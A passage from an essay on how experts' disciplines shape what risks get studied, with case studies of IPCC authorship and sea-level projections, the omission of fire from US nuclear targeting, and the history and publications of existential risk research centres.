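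The Summaries for Policymakers rely on this research even more. In the last four assessments, chapters in which modellers had written over 20% of the references made up 14.4% of all chapters but received 28.8% of the summaries' citations. Gusheva and colleagues suggest reasons that have little to do with the authors' training. These chapters tend to come early in the reports, and early chapters get more time when governments negotiate the summary. Delegates may also find global results easier to accept because they don't commit any particular country to anything. Petersen, who has been a Dutch government delegate, says governments want to control what the IPCC says about social behaviour and policy choices, so the findings that get through are mostly uncontroversial and held with high confidence. Interpretive social science seldom produces such findings. If this is right, a more varied group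 of authors could change the chapters without changing the summaries much.

Comparing the Fifth and Sixth Assessments gives a rough test of whether modellers are prominent in the reports because they are among the authors. In the Fifth, 21 modellers accounted for more than half of the integrated assessment references, and 16 of them were also report authors. In the Sixth, 23 modellers accounted for more than half, and 19 of them were report authors. The leading modellers were slightly better represented among the authors in the Sixth, but the share of references to their field fell. Modellers had written more than 10% of the references in over 60% of the Fifth's chapters, but in only 20% of the Sixth's.

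Gusheva and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the field had shrunk relative to other research on mitigation. Other possible reasons are that the Sixth Assessment had more chapters on other subjects and that an expert meeting had recommended appointing critics of the models as authors. The study can't rule out this last reason, which would be an effect of who the authors were. But having modellers among the authors evidently did not keep the modellers' share from falling. Gusheva and colleagues also say that greater diversity among authors "does not directly translate" into greater diversity in the evidence they assess.

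These modellers work in a nominally interdisciplinary field, but they share a method, computer modelling, and a view of mitigation as an economic problem. Most of those the reports cite work with one of four models, and more than half work in the United States, Germany or the Netherlands. An institution could hire physicists, economists and engineers, believe it had a good mix, and still end up with people who approach every question the same way.

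Researchers who share a method can miss dangers as well as solutions. Many of the models' scenarios rely on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. According to Petersen, the models account for little or none of what such policies would do to land use, food security or human rights, or of the politics of creating huge new plantations. Yet the IPCC's scenarios for keeping warming below 1.5°C or 2°C have relied heavily on this technique since the Fifth Assessment. Someone trained to study farming or land rights would have been more likely to notice that the proposed remedy creates dangers of its own. A disciplinary blind spot is therefore a plausible explanation, though other scholars did notice these dangers, and governments' preference for targets and global scenarios also encouraged this work.

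### The West Antarctic ice sheet

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, according to the IPCC's Fourth Assessment (2007). Warming brings more snow to Antarctica, which stores water as ice and lowers the sea slightly. But warming can also weaken the floating ice shelves that hold back the glaciers, so that the glaciers flow into the ocean faster. A computer model that represents the snowfall well but the glacier flow badly will underestimate the danger.

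In *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), an anthropologist and two colleagues used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the Fourth Assessment gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. In the Third Assessment, the IPCC had judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and given a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could disintegrate after that. While IPCC authors were writing the Fourth, new observations showed that parts of the ice sheet were already losing ice quickly. This undermined the models behind the earlier judgement, and the authors could not agree on a replacement.

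They did publish a table of sea-level rise for the 21st century, with a maximum of 59 centimetres. The table assumed that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica at the recently observed rate, and its caption called the figures a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text warned that the rise could be greater, but many readers remembered only the numbers. A climate scientist complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* that reporters and officials took the range as the full story.

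The IPCC had ice-sheet specialists for its Fourth Assessment. Its published author list includes ice sheets among the fields of four of the nine lead authors for the chapter on snow, ice and frozen ground. But that chapter covered observations, while another covered sea-level projections. According to Petersen's summary of the study, a reorganisation had given sea-level modellers the central role. This made it harder to include an upper limit for the ice sheets, partly because the modellers did not use evidence from palaeoclimatology, the study of past climates. That evidence includes periods when the sea rose by several metres within a century.

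Petersen attended the meeting where governments approved the report, and a diary entry from 31 January 2007 records a conversation with two of the authors. They did not know what would happen to Greenland and Antarctica, but faster melting could raise the sea by more than a metre. They could either mention that figure without a probability or say that they could not identify an upper limit. They chose the second, and the delegates accepted it. Petersen had wanted them to give their own judgement, drawing on several disciplines, instead of relying on models with known defects.

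Such estimates were possible. O'Reilly's *The Future of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet* cites a 2002 survey in which experts put the chance of the ice sheet's rapid disintegration within 200 years at 5%. Two studies published soon after the Fourth Assessment estimated total sea-level rise by 2100 at up to about 2 metres. The IPCC itself gave a plausible upper figure in its Sixth Assessment.

| Year | Source | What it gave |
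|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Third Assessment | West Antarctica stable until 2100; a very uncertain upper limit for ice loss afterwards |
| 2002 | Survey of experts | 5% chance of rapid disintegration within 200 years |
| 2007 | Fourth Assessment | At most 59 cm of sea-level rise by 2100, excluding any further speeding up of ice flow |
| 2008 | Pfeffer and colleagues | 0.8 to 2.0 m of sea-level rise by 2100 |
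| 2009 | Vermeer and Rahmstorf | 0.75 to 1.9 m of sea-level rise by 2100 |
| 2021 | Sixth Assessment | 2 m of sea-level rise by 2100 as a plausible upper figure, above the "likely" range |

Missing data are therefore only part of the explanation. The authors told O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer that the new observations were the main reason the earlier consensus collapsed, and there is no reason to doubt them. Without those observations there would have been no gap to fill. But the authors lacked reliable model results, and whether that prevents a numerical estimate depends on what a scientist accepts as evidence. According to Petersen, models of physical processes ranked above evidence from past climates within Working Group I.

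Comparing two working groups within the Fourth Assessment is more informative than the interviews. Working Group II also assessed how much the ice sheets could add to sea level in the long term, and it presented a range of possible outcomes and its confidence in them. Both groups worked for the IPCC at the same time, so the available evidence and its general rules can't easily account for the difference. The groups differed in their disciplines, but also in their tasks, since Working Group II had to describe risks to people and Working Group I had to describe the physical system.

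Physical scientists do sometimes give a range. Working Group I published the full spread of estimates for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, even though the estimates diverged widely. The habits of one writing team and the type of model it trusted seem to explain the treatment of West Antarctica better than a general difference between physical and social scientists does.

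Critics and defenders of the report disagree about whether the IPCC's pursuit of consensus was to blame. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that a premature drive for consensus had led Working Group I to understate the risk. A reply in the same journal, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of their statements misleading. According to Skeptical Science, the report's defenders pointed out that it had openly stated that there was no consensus on how much fast ice loss could add. The later interviews partly support the defenders, because nobody interviewed mentioned any pressure to agree. But consensus still affected the report, because its authors treated their lack of agreement as a reason to leave the number out, when they could have published the range of their disagreement. The 2012 study was not disinterested, since Oppenheimer had already criticised the report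 in print, but its finding about pressure to agree goes against the 2007 argument.

The general culture of science may also have contributed. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) suggest that norms such as restraint, objectivity and moderation lead scientists to understate alarming results, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". West Antarctica is one of their examples. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, recalls a lawyer asking him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued to grow. He could not immediately think of one, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern in private. If glaciologists were this reluctant to speak publicly, having more of them write the sea-level chapter might have changed little.

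The climate scientist Judith Curry drew a different lesson. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she saw no misconduct in the episode and thought that the Third Assessment had been overconfident. She thought the Fourth's mistake was that its authors failed to explain why they had become less certain. On this reading, leaving out the old projection was an improvement, and the damage came from a table that still looked complete. This fairly describes what went wrong for readers, but it does not explain why one chapter's authors preferred an incomplete table to a rough judgement.

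The later change in the IPCC's position can't show whether different authors would have produced a different number. More than 14 years passed between the 59 centimetres and the 2 metres, and the evidence and the models changed along with the people. The best evidence that the makeup of the author teams mattered is still the contrast between the two working groups in 2007. It suggests that the team that produces the number has to include people with the relevant knowledge and accept their kind of evidence.

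### Warming above 3°C

Nobody can say exactly how many pages the danger from ice sheets deserved, but researchers have estimated how likely each level of warming is, which gives a partial standard for judging coverage of high levels of warming. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared these probabilities with how often IPCC reports mention each temperature. Luke Kemp, one of the critics of existential risk research mentioned earlier, was a co-author, and Jehn has also reviewed research on catastrophic risks.

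They extracted the text of the Fifth Assessment's three main reports and three later special reports, and counted every temperature written in the form "3°C". They compared these counts with a 2015 estimate of the probability of different levels of warming by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. If carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, as it does by 2100 in many scenarios without strong climate policy, the chance of at least 3°C of warming would be about two-thirds, but temperatures of 3°C or more made up just over 10% of the mentions. The chance of at least 6°C would be 10%, but such temperatures made up less than 1%. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

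The size of this mismatch depends heavily on the assumptions. The mentions roughly match the probabilities if carbon dioxide reaches only 550 parts per million and the count leaves out the special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments requested at the 2015 Paris climate summit. Jehn and colleagues took 550 as the result of the climate policies that governments had already announced. They still found a large gap at 600. Some critics objected that more recent research gives a narrower range for climate sensitivity, which makes extreme warming less likely. Jehn accepted this in a reply on a page about *Betting on the best case*, but said the average estimate had hardly changed.

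The harm from 4°C of warming would also be much more than twice the harm from 2°C, so a report for people who manage risks should arguably give high temperatures more space than their probability alone would justify. This strengthens the case that high temperatures are neglected, provided that counting mentions is a good way to measure attention.

Raw counts of how often the IPCC reports mention each temperature overstate how much they say about extreme warming. A follow-up study, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), checked a random sample of 60 mentions of each temperature. Up to 4°C, about 70–90% of the mentions were about a change in global average temperature. Above 4°C, only 10–40% were, and the rest were about other things, such as local temperatures or climate sensitivity.

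Counting mentions of temperatures can also understate how much the reports cover high warming. Readers of the forum where Jehn posted the paper objected that most studies of the effects of climate change use a scenario called RCP8.5, in which emissions stay very high and the world warms by about 4.3°C. An author can discuss this scenario at length without stating a temperature. Readers also suspected that many mentions of 1.5°C and 2°C merely name the targets of the Paris Agreement. Jehn replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, far less than the shift in mentions of temperatures. This reasonably defends the claim that the focus has changed, but it does not show that coverage of high warming is low, because both assessments could have mentioned RCP8.5 often.

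The change over time is more useful for testing explanations. Jehn, Kemp and colleagues found that the first four assessments focused about equally on temperatures above and below 2°C. The balance shifted toward lower temperatures in the Fifth, and by the Sixth only 14% of mentions were of temperatures above 2°C. Excluding the special report lowers 1.5°C's share of the Sixth Assessment's mentions only from 49% to 45%, so that report was not the main reason for the shift.

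Disciplinary makeup is a weak explanation for this shift. Nothing in the studies of authors or citations suggests that the IPCC suddenly replaced people who worried about high temperatures with people who did not. The social sciences' share of citations was growing, but it is hard to see why that would favour 1.5°C over 4°C. Working Group I mentions high temperatures more often than the other two groups. Jehn, Kemp and colleagues attribute this to the group mostly comparing very low and very high emissions scenarios, which is a simpler explanation than its members' training.

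Consensus rules don't explain the change in coverage much better. Jehn and colleagues mention them as a possible cause, along with scientists' fear of being accused of alarmism, but the IPCC also worked by consensus in its early years, when its coverage was more balanced. Better news about the climate isn't a sufficient explanation either. The 2022 paper notes that existing policies still pointed to 2.5–2.9°C of warming by 2100, and that recent research had made both very low and very high climate sensitivity less likely.

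The timing fits a change in what governments wanted to know. They formally adopted the 2°C goal in 2010, shortly before the Fifth Assessment, in which mentions of 2°C rose sharply. They added the aim of 1.5°C in 2015, before the Sixth, in which 1.5°C became the temperature mentioned most often. Both of Jehn's papers give these goals as the most likely reason.

A lack of research on high temperatures could still have made the imbalance worse. The Fifth Assessment noted that estimates of the total effects of warming above 3°C were rare, and it could not cite studies that nobody had done. But governments' requests influence which studies exist. Petersen reports that integrated assessment modellers publish many more papers in the run-up to each IPCC report, and that the request for a report on 1.5°C marked a shift towards research driven by policy.

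That request resembles the experiment suggested for the hypothetical institute, in which the charter changes but the researchers stay the same. The match is imperfect because the IPCC appointed a new team of 91 authors for the special report. Still, they came from an existing research community that did not have to recruit a new discipline to study 1.5°C of warming. Jehn and colleagues ask why there has been no equivalent report on 3°C. On this evidence, a request from governments would probably do more to produce one than a change in the authors' disciplines.

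## US nuclear war planning: blast counted, fire left out

The offices that planned US nuclear attacks can show how one organisation's expertise develops over decades, which the IPCC can't because it appoints new authors for every assessment. Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, studied these offices in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), using declassified papers and interviews. For more than half a century, the planners calculated in detail what the blast of a nuclear weapon would destroy but left out the fires the weapon would start. Nuclear war is only a small part of research on catastrophic risk, but this is an unusually well-documented case of experts who knew about a danger and did not count it.

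### Blast and mass fire

A nuclear explosion sends out a blast wave of compressed air. Engineers measure it by its overpressure, the pressure above the normal atmospheric pressure of 14.7 pounds per square inch. Overpressure crushes buildings, and the winds that come with it knock them over. The explosion also gives off intense heat, which ignites paper, wood and furnishings over a wide area, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and electrical circuits. When many fires start almost at once, they can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Hot air rises from the whole area and more air rushes in from all sides. According to Atomic Archive's summary of *Whole World on Fire*, the average air temperature inside a mass fire is above the boiling point of water and the winds reach hurricane force.

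Fire matters more as weapons get bigger. The distance at which a weapon produces a given overpressure grows with the cube root of its yield, the energy it releases. Heat weakens with the square of the distance, so the distance at which it can set things alight grows roughly with the square root of the yield, ignoring what the air absorbs. A 300-kiloton weapon has 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast reaches about 2.7 times as far and its heat about 4.5 times as far.

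Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon that explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Burr (2004) recounts in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents, that a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles within tens of minutes. Burr also gives two estimates of how much damage a calculation misses if it leaves out fire. Eden's "very conservative" estimate is that fire doubles the damage. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which sponsored research on the effects of nuclear weapons, estimated that fire damage reaches two to five times as far as blast damage, which means it covers 4 to 25 times the area. The table applies these estimates to the Pentagon example.

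| Estimate | Area destroyed, counting blast only | Area destroyed, counting fire |
|---|---|---|
| Fire doubles the damage | 20–33 square miles | 40–65 square miles |
| Fire reaches twice as far as blast | 10–16 square miles | 40–65 square miles |
| Fire reaches five times as far as blast | 2–3 square miles | 40–65 square miles |

The range is wide partly because a bunker survives much more blast than a house does. The height of the explosion matters too. Zimmerman (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, objected that 1,500 feet is too low for a fair comparison with the Hiroshima bomb, which exploded at about 1,800 feet. Scaling that height by the cube root of the yield gives about 5,000 feet, and a higher burst spreads blast damage over a larger area. The physicist Harold Brode replied that a low burst makes sense if the target is the Pentagon, which has several floors underground. That is a good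 defence of the example, but Zimmerman's height would be better for judging damage to a whole city. Zimmerman agrees that very large weapons destroy mainly by fire.

### How the planners counted

In 1947 and 1948, analysts devised the first schemes for predicting atomic bomb damage. By the early 1950s, analysts working for Air Force intelligence had developed the Vulnerability Number system, which rated each type of target by how well it withstood blast. Planners could use this rating, the weapon's yield and its distance from the target to work out how likely the weapon was to do the damage they wanted. If the chance was too low, they could assign a bigger weapon or several weapons. The system had no equivalent rating for fire, so a target that would certainly burn down could still appear to need another bomb.

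### The engineers who stayed and the engineers who left

The United States gained experts on how cities burn during the Second World War. PHCPPros' *Fire and the Air War* describes a book of the same name about the fire protection engineers who helped plan the destruction of enemy cities and factories. Horatio Bond, chief engineer of the National Fire Protection Association, edited the book. One contributor, Forrest Sanborn, had worked for many years for companies that insured industrial property.

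In a letter also headed *Book Review on Fire*, Brode (2005) supports Eden's account that civil engineers with experience in structural dynamics, the study of how buildings respond to sudden forces, played important roles in the early development of the nuclear targeting method. No comparable experts on fire took part. Brode, who worked on nuclear blast for decades, doubts that this was intentional. His letter is the most direct evidence about staffing in this case, but it gives no count of who worked where.

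These engineers' interests affected what they measured. The teams that surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to quantify the blast damage. They also documented the fire damage in detail, but some complained that it made the blast damage harder to assess. Once weapons tests began, according to Lewis (2005) in another letter in *Book Review on Fire*, military engineers mostly tested simplified structures instead of models of Japanese buildings, and they ran experiments on ignition separately so that heat and blast would not interact. As the test results replaced the Japanese data, fire seemed less and less important. Before one test in 1953, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better.

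Separating blast from fire made sense for studying blast, but it left decades of expensive tests with little evidence about how fires combine. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that everything had burned down while the testers worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

The government kept paying for fire research, but mostly to protect Americans in an attack rather than to plan US strikes. Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists reports from annual meetings of fire researchers working for the Office of Civil Defense. In 1967 they discussed how fires spread, how to fight them and how people in shelters might survive.

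Moving these researchers to the targeting offices might not have helped. According to CISAC's synopsis of *Whole World on Fire*, expert communities outside the military reinforced the gap between knowledge of blast and knowledge of fire. Eden's *Response to My Critics* (2006) describes two camps with different disciplinary backgrounds. A few physicists, including Brode, analysed a burning region as a whole. A second group, made up of officials and engineers, used models in which fire spreads from place to place, and concluded that nobody could predict a firestorm. A fire expert from this second group could therefore have confirmed the planners' decision to leave fire out.

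### Warnings and a near change

People outside the targeting offices noticed the omission early. In 1952 three analysts at RAND, including the strategist Bernard Brodie and the economist Charles Hitch, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles away. The first unified US nuclear war plan, finished in 1960, still counted only blast. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, thought this might inflate the number of weapons required. The White House science adviser George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, told President Eisenhower the same year that the planners had neglected fire and fallout. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, said the plan demanded so much destruction that even the ruined facilities in Hiroshima would not have met its standard. Burke was not neutral, because he had opposed an arrangement that gave the Air Force control of the planning.

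The planners answered in a 1961 study that firestorms "may or may not occur". They pointed out that Nagasaki had not had one. Postol and Eden dispute this, arguing that the city's sloping valley drew the fire uphill like a fireplace.

Brode turned to the problem in the late 1970s. With funding from the Defense Nuclear Agency, Brode and Richard Small argued in 1983 that a nuclear explosion is certain to ignite a very large number of fires and that fire damage could be as predictable as blast damage. Over the next decade, Brode and colleagues developed a method that could have added fire to the Vulnerability Number system. The targeting staff repeatedly asked for more work, and in the early 1990s its deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, ended the research. Colley believed that fire was unpredictable and that there was no need to predict it: "to my mind, fire is gravy." In the American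 Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005), Eden reported that in October 2004 the war plan still did not count fire as a way of destroying targets.

Brode's career counts against the strong claim about disciplines, because he was a physicist who studied blast for decades and then studied fire without first becoming a fire engineer. The Defense Nuclear Agency also funded work that produced a usable method, but this didn't persuade the targeting staff to adopt it. The people who decide what to do about AI might likewise ignore papers about wages by the hypothetical AI safety institute's new economists.

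### Organisational frames

Eden explains the omission with the idea of an organisational frame. In a passage quoted in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006), she defines a frame as what an organisation counts as a problem, how it represents the problem, and which strategies and constraints it applies to solutions.

Before the Second World War, American air doctrine favoured precision attacks on targets that mattered to an enemy's war effort. High explosives suited this aim, so the Air Force needed to know how blast damages structures. It recruited people who could study this, and they designed surveys, tests and a rating system around blast. Each success made blast damage easier to calculate and gave the Air Force another reason to employ similar people. Few of them studied fire, so fire damage remained hard to calculate. Because planners had no method for predicting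 it, they concluded that it was inherently unpredictable.

Spinardi (2005) notes in a review of the book that early in the Cold War, Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, planned mainly to level cities. Fire would have been an obvious consideration for that purpose, but the command relied on Air Force intelligence to assess its targets, and the intelligence analysts considered only blast. The calculation therefore stayed the same even though the aim had changed, at least while another office kept supplying the data. This weakens the suggestion from the IPCC's history that a new request from above is usually enough to change what experts study.

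### Was fire too unpredictable?

The planners had some good reasons for leaving fire out. The spread of a fire depends on the weather, the buildings and what is inside them. Blast may also put out some fires, but tests of this had given contradictory results, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Zimmerman (2005), in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, adds that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which ruled out further large experiments.

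This explains why a planner in 1961 had no trustworthy formula for fire, but not why the government had spent so much more on finding one for blast. Brode thinks early targeting might have been different if researchers had put the same effort into fire. According to Spinardi, researchers in the one significant early fire study confused fires that spread from a few starting points with mass fires that begin in many places at once. When the study failed to produce a method, the planners concluded that prediction was impossible, although a failed study of the wrong kind of fire was weak evidence for that.

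A planner who must be confident of destroying a missile base can reasonably count only the most certain damage. But the same calculation understates how many civilians will die and overstates how many weapons are necessary. The planners in effect entered zero for fire, much as the IPCC's 2007 table added nothing for any further speedup in ice flow. Even a rough range would have been more useful to a president deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon.

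The unpredictability argument also can't fully explain the decision in the 1990s. Brode had a method by then, and Colley's remark about gravy would apply no matter how accurate it was, because a planner who thinks an attack is already devastating enough has no reason to pay for a better estimate.

### Interests, horror and disputed physics

The introduction to Eden's *City on Fire* (2004) points out that ignoring fire helped the planners justify a larger arsenal. In *Book Review on Fire*, Zimmerman read the book as alleging a conspiracy, and Eden (2005) replied that she had argued vigorously against the idea that organisational interests explained the omission. Brode and Lewis, who both worked on weapons effects for the military, say there was no conspiracy.

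Officials' interests can still affect a routine. In a 1957 letter among Burr's documents, Captain John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that questioned the habit of ignoring "bonus" effects and found that smaller weapons could do the required damage. According to Morse, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. His letter mentions fallout, not fire, so it does not prove that anyone suppressed research on fire, but it does suggest that some officials disliked the conclusion such research would lead to. There was also little pressure to correct the omission of fire, because no nuclear war tested the damage predictions. Bakich observes in a review that organisations become much less able to change established routines when the harm from keeping them is small or slow to appear.

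Hughes suggests that planners may have found firestorms too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would. Eden looked for evidence of this and found no particular sensitivity about fire among the military, though she acknowledges that research on senior officers might reveal more.

More seriously, Eden treats the physics as settled. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson noted that Brode's claims were highly contested, and Spinardi calls the empirical basis of Brode's model questionable, although its estimates broadly matched the damage from the atomic bombings. Eden concedes that the physical world may not behave as these physicists expect. Cunningham (2005), in another review titled *Whole World on Fire*, adds that readers may wonder whether she relies too much on a few central people. Brode, for example, is an important source for the book, a leading figure in it and one of its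 defenders. If he is wrong that fire damage is predictable, the planners had a better excuse for omitting it, though they would still have known far less about fire than they could have.

### Doctrine, recruitment and routine

Eden starts with the organisation's history and goals, which she says led it to recruit particular kinds of practitioners. The Air Force wanted to know about blast before it hired the civil engineers, so in her account their discipline was not the first cause of the missing fire calculations, though a critic who saw only the staff list in 1955 might have blamed them.

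Once hired, however, the engineers also reinforced the focus on blast. They chose which structures to test and which measurements to keep, and their results made blast look like the natural subject for the next round of work. Doctrine, recruitment and routine all favoured blast for so long that one organisation's history can't show how much each contributed. Hiring a few fire engineers into the targeting offices in 1947, with money for their own experiments, might have made a large difference. By 1990, new fire engineers would have had to challenge a rating system that had been in use for about 40 years.

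Britain would make a useful comparison because its air force preferred to bomb whole areas at night and quickly saw the value of incendiary bombs. If British nuclear planners also left out fire, the American doctrine of precision bombing would look less important as a cause. If they included it, Eden's explanation would be stronger, and their staff lists might show whether they had kept their fire experts. Eden asked historians about the British side but did not search the archives, and she calls such comparisons perhaps the most important and most difficult extension of her work.

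## Existential risk research centres

Fear of nuclear weapons did much to start the study of existential risk, but little of the field's literature is now about nuclear war. The US war planners who left out fire damage had to study nuclear attacks because that was their job. Existential risk researchers can choose among very different dangers, from asteroids to AI, so their training can have more influence on what they study.

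Existential risk research centres often use the wider term *global catastrophic risk*, which usually means a risk that could kill a significant fraction of humanity or do comparable damage to well-being worldwide. Many of the field's most prolific authors have worked at one or more of four organisations.

| Organisation | Started | Founders and their fields |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | 2005, closed 2024 | Nick Bostrom (philosophy) |
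| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), United States | 2011 | Seth Baum (geography), Tony Barrett (engineering and public policy) |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price (philosophy), Martin Rees (astrophysics), Jaan Tallinn (software) |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | 2017 | David Denkenberger (engineering) and others |

Philosophers helped to start both university centres, but the founders of the field's institutions were a more mixed group than its reputation suggests.

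### How an institute of philosophers came to study AI

FHI is the best documented of the four. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's history and admits that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute began with Bostrom and three paid researchers. Its first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement, such as using drugs to improve memory. AI was already one of the dangers that worried members most, but not yet a core part of their academic work.

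In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, and AI became one of its main subjects.

The institute therefore changed its agenda under the same director, and it hired the specialists after the change had begun, which counts against the strong claim about disciplines. A philosopher's training may still have made this change easier, because Bostrom could reason about a superintelligent machine in 2009, when nobody could run an experiment on one.

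Funding also influenced what FHI studied. According to Sandberg, its members sometimes worked on less relevant topics in the early years to bring in money. Between 2013 and 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin gave FHI £0.9 million for a joint project on whether insurers create a systemic risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and the institute later passed it on. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 with few conditions, so FHI could expand in the directions its members thought most important.

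The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew to about 40 staff, with teams for biosafety and AI governance. Its closing statement listed philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics among the fields it had recruited from. But FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg writes that senior hires whose home discipline was in another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". This may have kept the institute more philosophical than its members wanted. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up the governance team, which became the largest in the institute. The faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

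### What the field publishes

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025) is the first systematic bibliometric study of the field. In July 2024, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437.

They sorted these by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents in the collection also cite it. Suppose papers A and B both cite a report that no other paper in the collection cites, and a book that ten papers cite, including A and B. The report adds 1/2 to the strength of their link and the book adds 1/10, for a total of 0.6. If paper C shares only the book with A, the strength of their link is 0.1. Software then groups strongly linked documents into clusters.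 Documents in the same cluster tend to cite the same works, but their authors may have trained in different disciplines.

About half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to join the network, so Jehn and colleagues reviewed them by hand. They also removed clusters in which "existential risk" had another meaning, such as the threat an illness poses to one person. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. AI is the largest topic, with about a quarter of the publications in most years, followed closely by climate change. The other clusters cover the field's founding texts, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limits), food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. The whole literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

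Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, though governments seem to give it more attention. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the UN's digital library in which 69% of the mentions of existential hazards were about nuclear war. They attribute the gap to the field's history. Researchers have studied nuclear war as a separate subject since 1945, long before anyone coined the newer terms, and mostly still don't use them. If so, the search missed their work, and the gap isn't a sign of neglect, just as the British research programme's low spending on diseases that charities already cover isn't. Ecosystem collapse is also rare in the collection, possibly for the same reason.

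Conflict between great powers is a better candidate for a disciplinary blind spot. Jehn and colleagues found no document that explicitly examines it as a global catastrophic risk, and the research they suggest building on comes from political science and international relations. Political scientists study such wars, but they may have neglected the question of how one could lead to a global catastrophe. A keyword search can't establish that nobody in those fields has asked it.

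The study probably understates the amount of work on AI, because researchers publish much of the technical work on online forums, which OpenAlex does not cover. The study also leaves out research that serves the field's aims without using its vocabulary, such as one of Jehn's own papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war.

In 2020, publications on pandemics rose while output in every other cluster fell or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that people who had been studying other risks turned to COVID-19. If they are right, an urgent enough event led researchers to change topics faster than they could have retrained. But Jehn and colleagues did not track individual authors, so newcomers may have written many of the pandemic papers.

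Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60% of the publications. About 75% of the authors were men, judging by their first names, as were the ten most prolific. Only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology had nearly equal numbers of men and women.

Jehn and colleagues did not record the disciplines in which the authors they studied had trained. They suggest that the field has so many men partly because it grew out of philosophy and some of the sciences, where men are also over-represented. This is plausible, but it assumes a mix of disciplines that nobody has measured. A researcher's country and gender don't show their discipline either.

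The study recommends more research on risks other than AI. Its lead author worked at ALLFED, which competes with AI projects for grants, and Kemp was a co-author. Their data are public, so others can check the counts, but the view that AI gets too large a share is a judgement by people with a position in the debate.

### Food after a catastrophe

The food security cluster allows a small test because a few people wrote most of it. It began with two papers in 2015. In one, Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce compared the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce after a global catastrophe. In the other, they worked with Baum and two other colleagues to describe ways to make the food supply more resilient. Most of the later papers build on these.

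The typical scenario is a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption that fills the upper atmosphere with particles, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Researchers in the cluster have studied how to synthesise food chemically, grow protein from microbes and get nutrition from leaves.

Denkenberger and Pearce are both engineers, and much of this work treats famine as a problem of production. Climate scientists studying the same danger have instead simulated the climate after a nuclear war and used the results to estimate the effect on food supplies. Here the researchers' disciplines do seem to have affected the kind of work they did, as in the survey by Bo and colleagues, where groups with similar fears preferred different methods.

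Engineering training explains much less well why these engineers took up famine. Neither had trained in agriculture, and thousands of engineers with similar degrees never worked on the subject. According to Jehn and colleagues, the founding texts on existential risk directly inspired the cluster. The engineers' interest in catastrophe therefore probably came first, and their training then influenced which remedies seemed worth studying. If Denkenberger had gone into another field, the cluster might hardly exist, however many engineers worked on existential risk.

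A founder's research interest also needs funding. In 2025 ALLFED appealed for $800,000 and warned that it would otherwise have to cut its budget by half, while funders were shifting their priorities towards AI safety. A cut of that size would reduce the field's research on food even if its researchers' disciplines stayed the same.

### The techno-utopian approach

The best-known criticism of the field came from two researchers within it, Cremer, then at FHI, and Kemp, then at CSER. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), and again in a revised version published as a book chapter (2024), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated research on existential risk since Bostrom's early papers, and that it rests on three beliefs.

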